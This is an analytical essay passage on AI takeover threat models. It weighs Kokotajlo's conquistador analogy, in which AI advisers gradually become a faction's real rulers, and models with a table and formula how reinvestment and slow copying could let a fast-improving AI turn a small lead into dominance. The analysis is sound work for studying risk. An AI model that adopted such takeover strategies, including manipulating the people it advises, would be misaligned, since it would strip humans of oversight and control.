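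Estimates of fighting skill suggest that skill alone could not have overcome such numbers. The military historian Trevor Dupuy compared battles of the Second World War and estimated that 100 German soldiers were worth about 120 British or American ones, after allowing for weapons, terrain and other conditions. Historians have disputed even that advantage. By Kokotajlo's estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. If numbers and skill multiply, each Spaniard would have had to be worth about a thousand Aztec warriors for the two sides to be equal.

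The two figures measure different things, since Dupuy compared modern armies with similar weapons and training. But the gap between a factor of 1.2 and a factor of 1,000 is so large that much of the conquest must have come from something other than fighting better. Cortés closed most of that gap by persuading other people to fight for him, which a chess engine can't do because its opponent's pieces never change sides. His success is a reason to doubt that starting with far more resources guarantees safety.

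Kokotajlo therefore suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers that gradually become its real rulers. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of people equipped with AI, except that the people lose control. But modern governments know the history of conquest and have intelligence services that look for threats. And if the invaders' advantage was mainly experience, an AI would not start with it, since no AI has taken over a country. Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might make up for that lack of experience.

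The three cases show that a small force can sometimes prevail, but not how often. Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked successes, because all three conquests came from the same small region within a few decades. That makes pure luck less likely, but it also means the cases aren't independent, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Reinvestment and copying

Whether a small advantage in skill can grow into dominance without many allies depends largely on what happens to the gains. Suppose two firms start with equal output, and one firm finds an improvement each round that raises its output by 10% while its rival finds none. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of the rival's.

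| What happens to the improvements | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader reinvests, so each one adds 10% to a larger total | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 17.4 |
| The leader doesn't reinvest, so each one adds 10% of the starting output | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The leader reinvests, but the rival copies each one five rounds later | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| The leader reinvests, but the rival copies each one a round later | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

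The leader is equally skilled in every row. After 30 rounds, it produces more than 17 times as much as a rival that can't copy, but only 10% more than one that copies after each round. A leader that reinvests would overtake the combined output of nine such rivals in the 24th round if they couldn't copy, but never if they could copy within five rounds.

The leader keeps some of its gains even when a rival copies its improvements. Suppose both firms reinvest their profits, and the leader earns 11% a round because it is always one improvement ahead, while the rival earns 10%. After 30 rounds the leader would own 31% more. That is a comfortable lead in business but far from power over everyone else.

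In general, a lead that rivals copy after L rounds settles at

lead = 1.1^L

so it depends on how many improvements the leader can make before the rival catches up with the first. If copying takes six months and each improvement takes one month, L is 6 and the lead settles at 1.8. An AI that found an improvement every week would have 26 of them in that time, and the lead would reach 12. This is the most plausible way for speed to turn a modest advantage into a decisive one. It works only if the leader doesn't have to wait for a month-long experiment before each improvement, and if copying stays slow. A rival whose own AI cut the copying time from six months to five weeks would bring the lead back down to 1.6.
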